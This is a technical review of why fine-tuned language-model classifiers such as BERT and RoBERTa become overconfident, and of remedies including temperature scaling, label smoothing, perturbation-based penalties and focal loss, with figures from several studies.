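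The underconfidence makes sense because the test set didn't contain the same share of random label errors as the 20% training set. If it had, Laya's accuracy would have been about 68%, slightly below its mean confidence of 71%. Laya's training software also fits temperatures on held-back training data with the same errors, which would have pushed its confidence toward its accuracy on such labels. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the wrong labels in the training loss.

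## Why does fine-tuning produce overconfidence?

Fine-tuning can make a classifier overconfident because its loss on the training texts keeps falling as confidence rises, even after accuracy on new texts has stopped improving. Once a large network has learned to label nearly all its training texts correctly, as it often can, further training lowers the loss mainly by raising confidence in those correct labels. The network then labels new texts with similarly high confidence, even though it still gets some of them wrong.

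### A two-class example

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and gives every text the same logit gap m, so that the logit of the predicted class is always m higher than the other one. Its confidence is c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) on a text it gets right, and m more than that on a text it gets wrong. With an accuracy of a, the average loss is

L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − a) · m

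and its slope is

dL/dm = c − a

The slope of the loss equals confidence minus accuracy, which measures overconfidence. The loss therefore falls while the classifier is underconfident, reaches its minimum when confidence equals accuracy, and rises when the classifier is overconfident.

Suppose the classifier is right on all its training texts but on only 90% of test texts. On the training texts, the slope of the loss is c − 1, which is negative for any gap m, so training always increases the gap. On the test texts, the loss is lowest at m = ln 9, or about 2.2.

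| Logit gap m | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence minus test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.41 | −17 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.42 | +8 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | +10 |

As the logit gap grows from 4 to 8, overconfidence rises by less than two points because it can't exceed the error rate, but the test loss nearly doubles. At a gap of 8, the classifier mislabels one text in ten, although its confidence implies about one error in 3,000.

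In a real classifier the gap differs from text to text, but a similar argument holds. If the correct class has the highest logit on every training text, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on all of them. Training can do this by doubling the weights of the last layer, which doesn't change any predicted class. The effect is the same as a temperature of 0.5, so a temperature above 1 can later reverse it.

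Two things limit how far confidence rises. First, the gradient that widens the logit gap is proportional to 1 − c, which falls from 0.10 at a gap of 2.2 to 0.02 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. How high confidence gets therefore depends on the number of updates and the learning rate. Second, the classifier misclassifies some training texts. If it gets 98% of them right, the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.98, which is 8 points above its test accuracy.

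In this simple model, training produces overconfidence equal to training accuracy minus test accuracy. A negative difference means underconfidence. Laya, the encoder that Intel researchers trained on partly wrong labels and tested on clean ones, became underconfident. The simple model predicts this if Laya didn't memorise the wrong labels, because its training accuracy would then have been lower than its test accuracy.

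Repeated passes over the training texts contribute to overconfidence because they raise training accuracy above test accuracy. During the first epoch every text is new to the network, so its loss on that text is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen text. If the network is too confident, it gets some of these texts wrong at high confidence, and the updates lower its confidence. In later epochs it has already learned the labels of many texts, so it makes fewer mistakes and this correction weakens. The network has far more opportunity to memorise in ten epochs on 7,000 newsgroup posts than in three epochs on half a million sentence pairs.

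In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same link between loss and calibration to explain why large language models are often well calibrated before any further training. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence would reduce its test loss. They argue that pre-training with cross-entropy should already have made this easy improvement. After many epochs on a small labelled set, however, lowering confidence would still reduce test loss but would increase training loss, so training doesn't correct the overconfidence.

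### Stopping by accuracy

Practitioners often decide how long to train by keeping the version of the network with the highest accuracy on held-out texts, but this doesn't detect growing overconfidence. In the two-class example, accuracy is 90% at every gap, so a gap of 8 looks as good as a gap of 2.2. Keeping the version with the lowest held-out loss would give a gap of 2.2.

Keeping the most accurate version of a model conflicts with keeping the one with the lowest loss when accuracy still rises slowly late in training. If accuracy rose from 90% to 91% while the logit gap grew from 2.2 to 4, the test loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.38. The later version would be more accurate but overconfident by 7 points, while the earlier one would have the lower loss and be calibrated. A developer who plans to correct the probabilities afterwards may reasonably prefer the later version.

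Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, fine-tuned each model for two to four epochs and chose the number by accuracy on held-out data. For SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, they had 910 held-out texts. With so few, an accuracy of 90% varies by about one point by chance, so they could easily have chosen more epochs for no real gain.

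### Six factors in RoBERTa and T5

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and ECE while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base and T5-base to classify texts by sentiment, inference, news section and question topic. They put each text into a template with a blank and fine-tuned the whole network to fill the blank, without adding a classification layer. For example, they put "It was ___" before a review and trained the model to fill in "good" or "bad". The models still became overconfident, so overconfidence doesn't require the untrained layer that developers usually add.

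The table lists the six factors studied. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a network, and soft prompts are trainable vectors added to its input. Both leave the original weights fixed.

| Factor | What they compared | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Repeated measurements during training | Confidence and ECE keep rising after accuracy levels off |
| Training texts | 0 to 1,024 per class, or 8,192 on MNLI | ECE fluctuates; RoBERTa's confidence tends to rise with more texts |
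| Trainable parameters | Adapters of width 1 to 1,024 | Accuracy stays flat while confidence and ECE rise |
| | 1 to 50 soft-prompt vectors | Accuracy and confidence rise together, and ECE falls |
| Model size | Six sizes of RoBERTa, four of T5 | ECE falls where accuracy improves a lot and rises where it has levelled off |
| Pre-training | Pre-trained networks, the same networks with random starting weights, and three older methods | Pre-training lowers ECE on SST-2 and AG News, with little benefit on MNLI and Yahoo |
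| Task difficulty | Easier and harder datasets | Determines how soon accuracy levels off |

Chen and colleagues explain all of these results by how closely the model fits its training data. In what they call the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy barely changes but confidence keeps rising, and ECE rises with it. This state corresponds to the rows of the two-class table with gaps above 2.2.

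On SST-2 and MNLI, larger versions of T5 were substantially more accurate and had lower expected calibration error (ECE). On Yahoo, larger versions of T5 and RoBERTa were more confident but only slightly more accurate, and their ECE was higher. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why earlier research found that larger language models are better calibrated, since that research used tasks on which the models were still far from their best accuracy.

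### Do the models learn to be calibrated?

Chen and colleagues observed that ECE rises when the models over-fit, and that average confidence in wrong answers rises throughout training. From this they conclude that pre-trained models don't learn to become calibrated during training.

Rising ECE is good evidence of growing overconfidence, because accuracy has levelled off by then. Rising confidence in wrong answers is much weaker evidence, because it can happen while a classifier stays calibrated. The calibrated classifier in the two-class example has the same confidence, 0.90, in its right and wrong answers. If its accuracy rose from 60% to 90% and its confidence always matched its accuracy, its confidence in wrong answers would also rise from 0.60 to 0.90.

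Their figures for RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning do show clear overconfidence. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and confidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Mean confidence when wrong (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon food reviews | 90.9 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 7.3 | 80% |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 86.9 | 98.2 | 92.9 | 11.2 | 86% |
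| MNLI (inference) | 85.9 | 96.2 | 87.4 | 10.3 | 73% |
| DynaSent (sentiment) | 78.6 | 94.6 | 88.1 | 16.0 | 75% |

(The published ECEs for MNLI and Civil Comments are about one point lower than the gaps shown here. That can't happen if both figures come from the same predictions, because ECE is never smaller than the signed gap.)

In all four rows, RoBERTa's confidence accounts for only about a fifth of its errors. The shares are as high as those for Kong and colleagues' newsgroup classifiers, but the training sets are larger, with 24,000 food reviews, 48,000 comments and 373,067 MNLI pairs. This is further evidence that a large training set doesn't prevent overconfidence.

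Training length may explain the MNLI result. In their experiment on training steps, Chen and colleagues trained on MNLI for about 225,000 updates, while Desai and Durrett's three epochs on SNLI come to about 103,000. Dan and Roth fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for at most four epochs and got an ECE of 4.7 points at an accuracy of 84.0%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups used different models, BERT and RoBERTa, and fine-tuned them differently.

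Chen and colleagues also question Desai and Durrett's conclusion, suggesting that a low ECE on familiar text may only reflect high accuracy combined with high confidence in every answer. This doesn't fit Desai and Durrett's figures well. A classifier almost certain of every answer would have an ECE close to its error rate, but Desai and Durrett's BERT had an ECE of at most 28% of its error rate on the three original tasks. A better explanation is that their models stopped training before confidence rose far above accuracy. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that calibration results for over-fitted models may depend on how a group trained them.

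### Early and late versions of a model

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern over time in other kinds of model. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, they tracked validation accuracy and ECE for two image classifiers and for Llama 3 8B, a language model they fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

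Among the versions of a ResNet-50 image classifier that were compared, the one from epoch 60 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The earliest, from epoch 40, had the highest ECE and the lowest accuracy. By epoch 200, the classifier was more accurate than at epoch 60 but less well calibrated.

The fine-tuned Llama models ended up almost certain of every answer.

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | ECE ÷ error rate |
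|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 81.3 | 17.2 | 92% |
| ARC-Easy | 92.8 | 6.5 | 91% |
| SciQ | 93.4 | 6.4 | 97% |

Xie and colleagues also split images into certain and uncertain groups by the early classifier's confidence. As ordinary training continued, confidence on the uncertain images rose toward that on the certain ones. This is worse than the two-class example, where every text has the same gap from the start. If training makes hard and easy cases look alike, a single temperature can lower confidence on both but can't separate them again.

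To test whether the early version holds useful information, the researchers trained new models to stay close to the predictions and internal features of either an early version or a late one. On ARC-Challenge, Llama had an ECE of 3.6 points and an accuracy of 80.9% with the early version as the guide, compared with 9.7 points and 80.1% with the late version. The late version had been more accurate on validation data, so choosing the guide by accuracy would have given worse calibration.

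None of these experiments used BERT or RoBERTa. The closest evidence from masked language models is Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa curves, the rising ECE in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, and the sharp rise in Laya's ECE with longer training on the same rows. Because such different models show the same pattern, the cause is probably the training procedure rather than anything particular to BERT.

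### Is the network too large?

Kong and colleagues attributed overconfidence to networks having too many parameters for the amount of labelled data. If model size were the main cause, smaller versions of BERT should be clearly better calibrated.

Dan and Roth tested this with BERT models that share an architecture and pre-training data but differ in number of layers and width (the length of each token's vector). The smallest has 4 million parameters and BERT-base has 110 million. They also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT-base but reuses the same weights in each layer, so it has only 12 million parameters. The table shows ECE in points on text like the training data, averaged over five runs.

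| Model (layers, width) | SNLI | MNLI | CoLA | SST-2 | QQP | TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (2, 128) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Mini (4, 256) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Small (4, 512) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Medium (8, 512) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| BERT-base (12, 768) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

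Dan and Roth conclude that smaller models are as well calibrated as BERT-base on familiar text, and often better, but "often" overstates the result. The smallest model had a lower ECE than BERT-base on four of the six tasks, one of them by only 0.1 points. The three middle sizes beat BERT-base in six of eighteen comparisons. Average ECE over the six tasks was 3.7 for the smallest model, 4.6 to 5.4 for the middle sizes and 4.5 for BERT-base, so it doesn't rise steadily with size.

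The smallest model's low ECE on CoLA is also less impressive than it looks, because the model had probably learned little more than to answer "acceptable" with a confidence of about 0.7. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable English, and the model's accuracy was 69.4%.

Comparing ECE with the error rate gives the capacity explanation more support. The smallest model, with 4 million parameters, makes many more mistakes, so it has more room to be overconfident, yet its ECE averages 19% of its error rate, against 38% for BERT-base. The middle sizes average between 30% and 40%. The smallest model may be unable to fit all its training labels, and the remaining mistakes would keep its confidence lower. If this explanation is right, capacity matters mainly up to the point where a network can fit its training labels.

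ALBERT is the strongest evidence that having more parameters causes overconfidence. Its accuracy is close to BERT-base's on most tasks, and its ECE is lower on five of the six. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because ALBERT was also pre-trained differently, and sharing weights between layers changes more than the number of parameters.

The SST-2 results suggest that long training on small datasets isn't the only cause of overconfidence. BERT-base had an ECE of 8.1 on SST-2, 86% of its error rate, after at most four epochs on 67,349 texts. However, most of those texts are phrases cut from about 7,000 review sentences, so the network trains on the same words and opinions many times in each epoch. The number of distinct texts may therefore predict overconfidence better than the size of the dataset.

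### Larger models on new domains

The larger models had an advantage on text from a new source. Dan and Roth trained the same models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI, and trained them on Quora pairs (QQP) and tested them on tweets. The mean confidence column is based on the assumption that each model was overconfident in every bin.

| Model | SNLI to MNLI: accuracy (%) | SNLI to MNLI: ECE | SNLI to MNLI: mean confidence (%) | QQP to tweets: ECE |
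|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 47.7 | 19.6 | 67.4 | 8.9 |
| Mini | 56.6 | 15.6 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Small | 57.6 | 14.6 | 72.2 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 63.1 | 15.4 | 78.6 | 8.8 |
| BERT-base | 69.9 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 7.6 |
| ALBERT | 67.1 | 8.4 | 75.5 | 8.1 |

BERT-base had the lowest ECE in both shifts, but it probably wasn't less confident than the small models. On MNLI its mean confidence was about 10 points higher than the smallest model's, and its accuracy was 22 points higher. Its ECE was lower because it stayed accurate on unfamiliar text. On the tweets, where every model's accuracy was between 86% and 87.4%, the ECEs were also much closer together.

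BERT-base's expected calibration errors (ECEs) are within one percentage point of those Desai and Durrett reported in 2020 for the same model and distribution shifts. Their lower figures can therefore be reproduced with a similar amount of training.

Xiao and colleagues compared base and large versions of five model families. The base versions had 109 to 140 million parameters, and the large versions had 335 to 350 million. The large versions had slightly higher ECEs on familiar sentiment and inference data and lower ECEs on new domains. Dan and Roth found the same pattern, also with only a small difference on familiar text.

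SWAG, where the model chooses between four continuations, was the exception: the large versions were significantly better calibrated on familiar text too. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when they reason. Chen and colleagues' two states offer a simpler explanation. BERT-base is right on about 79% of SWAG questions, compared with about 90% of SNLI pairs, so a larger model has more room to improve its accuracy on SWAG, and ECE doesn't grow if accuracy rises as much as confidence.

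Model size alone therefore explains little of the difference in calibration between fine-tuned BERT models. Extra capacity worsens calibration when it improves the fit to the training texts without improving accuracy on new ones. The adapter experiment shows this most directly, because Chen and colleagues changed only the number of trainable parameters, and ECE rose while accuracy stayed flat.

### Does more pre-training text help?

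The evidence that a larger pre-training corpus improves calibration is suggestive at best. It comes from Xiao and colleagues' comparison, which found BERT worse calibrated on familiar text than four newer models. BERT was pre-trained on 16 GB of text, DeBERTa on 85 GB, and RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA on 161 GB each.

Those models also differ in their pre-training tasks and other details, and Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to pre-train new models that differed only in their corpus. Corpus size can't explain the differences among the newer models either, because ELECTRA and XLNet were pre-trained on the same amount of text, yet their results on new domains were very different.

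Comparing pre-trained networks with randomly initialised ones of the same architecture is a more controlled test of whether pre-training matters. In this comparison, pre-training lowered ECE on only two of four datasets. Pre-training gives a network a better starting point for accuracy but also makes the training texts easier to fit, so overall it can improve or worsen calibration.

### High confidence on unfamiliar text

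Larger logits can also raise confidence on text that fits none of the classes. Suppose the shop's classifier gives a question about job openings logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, for a confidence of 0.51. If further training quadruples every logit, the confidence rises to 0.87, although the classifier has learned nothing about job openings.

Chen and colleagues measured confidence on sentences from novels and on strings of twenty random words. RoBERTa's average confidence was very high after training on SST-2 and somewhat lower after training on Yahoo topics.

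| Training data | Familiar text | Sentences from novels | Random words | Lowest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 98.3% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Yahoo (10 classes) | 90.2% | 72.2% | 78.5% | 10% |

The paper attributes the difference between the rows to the difficulty of the training dataset. The datasets also differ in their number of classes, which could account for part of the gap. A sentence from a novel can also express a positive or negative feeling, so random words are a clearer test for the sentiment classifier. In both rows, RoBERTa was more confident about random words than about real sentences.

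Why the last layer produces such scores is clearer from research on images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, start from the formula for a logit, which ignores any constant term:

zₖ = |wₖ| · |h| · cos θₖ

Here h is the vector that the network computes for an input, wₖ is the last layer's row of weights for class k, and θₖ is the angle between h and wₖ. The length of h works like an inverse temperature. Halving it halves the logits, which is the same as dividing them by T = 2.

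Pearce and colleagues argue that a deep network keeps only the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar input usually has few of those features, or has them in unusual combinations, so the network's vector for it is shorter or points between the classes. Either change tends to lower confidence. This explains why confidence can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs fairly well, even though the network wasn't trained for that.

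The filter can fail in two main ways. In extrapolation, the vector falls in a region that has no training examples but is far from any boundary between classes, so the formula still gives high confidence. In overlap, an unfamiliar input gets nearly the same vector as a training example. For the shop, a question about becoming a delivery driver might get almost the same vector as one about a late delivery, and then no method that uses only the vector could tell them apart.

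To find out whether extrapolation or overlap matters more, Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They compared a detector based on the softmax probabilities with one that estimates how common a vector is among the training examples. The second detector can flag vectors in an empty region even when the classifier is confident there, so they counted its improvement in AUROC over the first as the effect of extrapolation and the remaining gap to 100% as the effect of overlap.

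| Training images | AUROC lost to extrapolation (points) | AUROC lost to overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The published table prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC beside it and the published mean both imply 10.7.)

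Overlap did more harm on average, but extrapolation did more on the two simplest datasets. The split is approximate because the first column includes cases where a training image is ambiguous and so has low confidence. The second column includes any error in estimating how common a vector is, so it may overstate overlap.

These results come entirely from images and concern detection, not calibration. The same calculation can be done roughly for RoBERTa using results from Chen, Yang and colleagues, who tested detectors on unseen news categories and assistant requests. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 77.8% using confidence and 88.5% using distance from the training vectors. By Pearce and colleagues' reasoning, about 11 points of confidence's shortfall from 100% would come from extrapolation and about 12 from overlap. The overlap figure is even less certain for RoBERTa because the distance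 measure is simpler than Pearce and colleagues' density estimate.

Pre-training nearly eliminated the losses from extrapolation and overlap for images. In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on five other image datasets, and it lost an average of 0.2 points to extrapolation and less than 0.1 to overlap. Overlap was unlikely, though, because the datasets were as different as satellite photographs and flowers. Fine-tuned RoBERTa does worse even on text from unrelated sources. Uppaal and colleagues' distance detectors caught almost all such text before fine-tuning but missed more of it afterwards, so some of the overlap in language models seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

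## What reduces overconfidence, and does it work out of distribution?

Several methods cut the calibration error of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa by at least half on text similar to their fine-tuning data. On text from a new source, the same methods usually leave much of the overconfidence, and some make the models underconfident.

A remedy can lower a classifier's confidence, which helps a fixed threshold catch more mistakes. It can also improve how confidence ranks texts, with or without lowering confidence overall.

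### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs only enough labelled texts to fit one number. Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures on the original tasks and also applied them to the new sources. The table gives ECE in points and includes label smoothing, which trains the model on softened targets.

| Test set | BERT, ordinary | BERT, temperature | BERT, smoothing | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, temperature | RoBERTa, smoothing |
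|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI (new source) | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB (new source) | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG (new source) | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

On the original tasks, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.8–1.1 points. Kong and colleagues started with much larger calibration errors, and more error remained after scaling. Their ECE on all 20 newsgroups fell only from 11.6 to 8.2, and in the other five set-ups it fell by 34% to 60%. They argue that a single temperature isn't flexible enough.

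On new sources, scaling roughly halved the error for MNLI, but made only a small difference for the tweets and almost none for HellaSWAG.

### Why a temperature doesn't carry over

The right temperature depends on both the size of the logits and the accuracy, and a new source can change either. In the two-class example where every text has the same logit gap m, the temperature that brings confidence down to an accuracy of a is

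T = m / ln(a / (1 − a))

Suppose a two-class model has a gap of 4 between its logits on every familiar text and classifies 90% of them correctly. Its confidence is then 98%, and a temperature of 1.82 lowers that to match the accuracy. On text from a new source, the gap shrinks to 3 and accuracy falls to 75%. The same temperature lowers confidence from 95% to 84%, which is still 9 points too high. Matching the accuracy on the new source would require a temperature of 2.73.

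BERT's result on HellaSWAG is an extreme case. Its temperature on SWAG was almost exactly 1, and a developer could not have told from the SWAG data that HellaSWAG needed a much higher one.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with larger errors. For RoBERTa trained on MNLI, temperature scaling cut ECE from 9.5 to 0.9 points on MNLI, but only from 39.7 to 26.7 on HANS and from 61.1 to 45.6 on ANLI. Temperature scaling can also make a model underconfident when the new text is easier. After training on DynaSent, a difficult sentiment dataset, the scaled RoBERTa had 85.1% confidence and 87.9% accuracy on an easier sentiment dataset.

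Labelled examples from the new source solve part of this problem, as Piccolo and colleagues found with their multilingual emotion encoders.

Temperature scaling raised NBAUCC, the score Kong and colleagues use for detecting text that fits no class, in all six of their set-ups, although they say it can't improve calibration on out-of-distribution text. The score rose from 21.7 to 32.6 for film reviews shown to the newsgroup classifier and from 2.7 to 6.6 for the unseen newsgroups. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every text, so more of the unfamiliar ones drop below 0.5, but it can't lower confidence only on unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues' sentiment RoBERTa was still 87.5% confident on random words after scaling, compared with 96.3% before.

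### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets. With a smoothing value α of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.9, and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. The loss on a correctly labelled text is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, so training stops widening the logit gap once confidence reaches that level.

Desai and Durrett found that label smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE on out-of-distribution HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1 points, but raised it on SWAG, the dataset used for fine-tuning, from 1.8 to 8.8. In-distribution ECE rose for both BERT and RoBERTa on all three tasks.

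They conclude that smoothing is generally more effective out of domain, but this depends on the baseline. Smoothing had lower ECE than ordinary training without correction in five of six cases. It had lower ECE than ordinary training with temperature scaling in only three of six, and two of those three were on HellaSWAG, where the errors differed greatly between the two halves of the data.

### Is the error after smoothing underconfidence?

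The calibration errors that smoothing caused on the original tasks are probably underconfidence. If RoBERTa's 6.38-point error on SNLI were overconfidence, its average confidence there would be about 97.6%, far above the 90% training target. On SWAG it would be about 91.3%, also above the target. Underconfidence would put the averages at about 85% and 74%, which is much more plausible given that target. These figures assume that smoothing left accuracy roughly unchanged and that most bins err in the same direction.

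The effect of adding temperature scaling points the same way. It made the smoothed models worse on all three original tasks, for example raising RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI from 6.38 to 8.70. A temperature chosen to calibrate these models shouldn't do that. Desai and Durrett describe choosing it by calibration error, but the numbers look more like a fit to the smoothed targets. A classifier with accuracy a that matched such targets on average would have a confidence of

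a(1 − α) + (1 − a) · α / (K − 1)

For RoBERTa on SNLI, the formula gives 82.5%, which is 8.7 points below the model's accuracy. The formula also comes within half a point of the published ECE for BERT on SNLI and for both models on QQP. On SWAG it predicts 7 to 8 points, but the published errors are about 11, so it can't fully explain them.

Chen and colleagues report both confidence and accuracy, which shows whether their models are overconfident or underconfident. After smoothing, RoBERTa's average confidence was between 86% and 89% on four datasets, while its accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%.

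| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon food reviews | 91.9 | 88.5 | −3.4 | 6.7 |
| Civil Comments | 87.9 | 87.7 | −0.2 | 9.5 |
| MNLI | 86.3 | 86.9 | +0.6 | 4.4 |
| DynaSent | 76.5 | 86.0 | +9.5 | 9.5 |

Smoothing produced underconfidence on the easiest dataset and left overconfidence on the hardest. On Civil Comments, underconfidence and overconfidence almost cancel in the average, but the ECE of 9.5 shows that both are present.

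This also explains why smoothing failed on Desai and Durrett's familiar text but worked on Kong and colleagues'. There, it lowered ECE in all six set-ups, from an average of 9.2 points to 4.7. Their 15-topic newsgroup classifier averaged about 97% confidence but was 87% accurate, so pulling confidence towards 90% removed most of the excess. Desai and Durrett's BERT had only about 2.5 points of calibration error to remove, and smoothing lowered its confidence too far. Kong and colleagues also used ECE on development data to choose a smoothing value of 0.05 or 0.1, which would have limited any overshoot.

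Xiao and colleagues found that a BERT model trained with smoothing had a lower ECE on new sources than on familiar ones. Underconfidence on familiar text would explain this, because a drop in accuracy on new sources would bring accuracy closer to the model's confidence.

### Training on altered texts

Kong and colleagues designed a method to reduce overconfidence on both familiar text and text that fits no class. It adds two penalties to the usual loss, both computed on slightly altered copies of the training texts. The method alters a text's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the network's input, because words can't be changed by small amounts.

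One penalty uses mixed labels to discourage extreme confidence on familiar text. Take a post from the hockey newsgroup and a random partner from the same training batch, say a post about medicine. The procedure adds random noise of at most 0.0001 to every number in the hockey post's embeddings. It then works out which way to move each number so that the network's features for the post come closer to those for its partner, and takes one step of 0.0001 in that direction. The result never ends up more than 0.0001 from the original in any number. Its label is 0.9 hockey and 0.1 medicine, and the penalty grows as the network's probabilities depart from that label. (The paper's printed formula for distance is actually cosine similarity, which would push the two posts apart if minimized, but the description makes the aim clear.)

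The other penalty targets unfamiliar text. The method adds noise of up to 0.001 to the numbers representing the hockey post, then moves each number in the direction that increases the classifier's loss on "hockey". The largest final change to any number is exactly 0.001, ten times the limit for the mixed-label copy. The penalty is the negative entropy of the classifier's output for this altered copy, which is lowest when all classes have equal probability. Kong and colleagues rely on earlier research suggesting that such directions lead away from the region that real data occupies, which they call the data manifold.

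If this second alteration is too small, the network learns to assign low confidence to inputs very close to real posts, and the resulting underconfidence sharply raises ECE. If it is too large, the network gets worse at detecting unfamiliar text.

The table compares the full method's results with those of simpler ones, all averaged over five runs. The confidence penalty rewards high-entropy predictions on the real training texts, and mixup trains on blends of two texts and their labels. NBAUCC is on a scale of 0 to 100, and higher is better.

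| Method | ECE, 20 newsgroups | Mean ECE, six set-ups | NBAUCC, film reviews | NBAUCC, unseen newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.6 | 9.2 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.2 | 5.0 | 32.6 | 6.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.2 | 6.1 | 25.1 | 4.0 |
| Mixup | 9.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 | 5.9 |
| Label smoothing | 6.2 | 4.7 | 41.1 | 5.7 |
| Confidence penalty | 6.1 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 8.8 |
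| Both penalties on altered texts | 4.4 | 3.5 | 63.9 | 9.7 |

The full method had the lowest ECE in five of the six set-ups and the highest NBAUCC in all six, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning. The large gain was on text from an unrelated source. On the unseen newsgroups, its score of 9.7 is still very poor, since a detector that flagged every post would get an F1 of 37 at any threshold.

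These scores show that confidence on unfamiliar text fell, but not whether the ranking of texts by confidence also improved. NBAUCC rises when confidence falls, even if the order stays the same. The experiments also don't cover text from new sources that still fits the training classes.

### Which penalty does the work?

Kong and colleagues also trained with each penalty alone. "Radius" in the table is the largest change allowed in the mixed-label copies.

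| Penalties used | 15 groups: accuracy (%) | 15 groups: ECE | Unseen groups: NBAUCC | 20 groups: accuracy (%) | 20 groups: ECE | Film reviews: NBAUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 84.6 | 11.6 | 21.7 |
| Equal probabilities only | 86.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 83.9 | 8.0 | 55.4 |
| Mixed labels only, radius 0.00001 | 87.6 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 85.4 | 6.4 | 35.7 |
| Mixed labels only, radius 0.001 | 88.3 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 85.7 | 4.4 | 38.0 |
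| Mixed labels only, radius 0.01 | 88.7 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 85.6 | 5.0 | 35.8 |
| Both, radius 0.0001 | 87.4 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 84.5 | 4.4 | 63.9 |

On familiar text, the mixed-label penalty alone matches or beats the full method, with accuracy about a point higher. The comparison somewhat favors the mixed-label penalty because it uses the best of several radii, chosen after the results were known. The equal-probability penalty matters mainly for unrelated text, where it accounts for most of the rise from 21.7 to 63.9.

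At the smallest radius, the mixed-label penalty gives almost the same ECE as label smoothing (4.7 and 6.4 points, against 4.4 and 6.2). This makes sense because a copy that differs from the original post by 0.00001 is nearly the same post with a softer label. The further gains at larger radii suggest that moving the text towards its partner helps beyond the effect of softening the label.

### Focal loss

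Focal loss gives less weight to texts that the network already gets right by adding a factor to the usual loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 3, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.9, so a text with p = 0.9 has very little further influence. Xiao and colleagues used γ = 5 for texts where p was below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

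They fine-tuned BERT-base with five losses on the three tasks from their domain-shift comparison. Focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE (a penalty that approximates calibration error during training) all calibrated the model better than cross-entropy or a loss based on the Brier score. They recommend focal loss because its ECE was competitively low on all three tasks, before and after the shift.

It also separated the original and new sources best, so it changed the ranking of confidence scores as well as their overall level. This separation isn't needed where a classifier stays accurate on the new source.

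### Averaging several predictions

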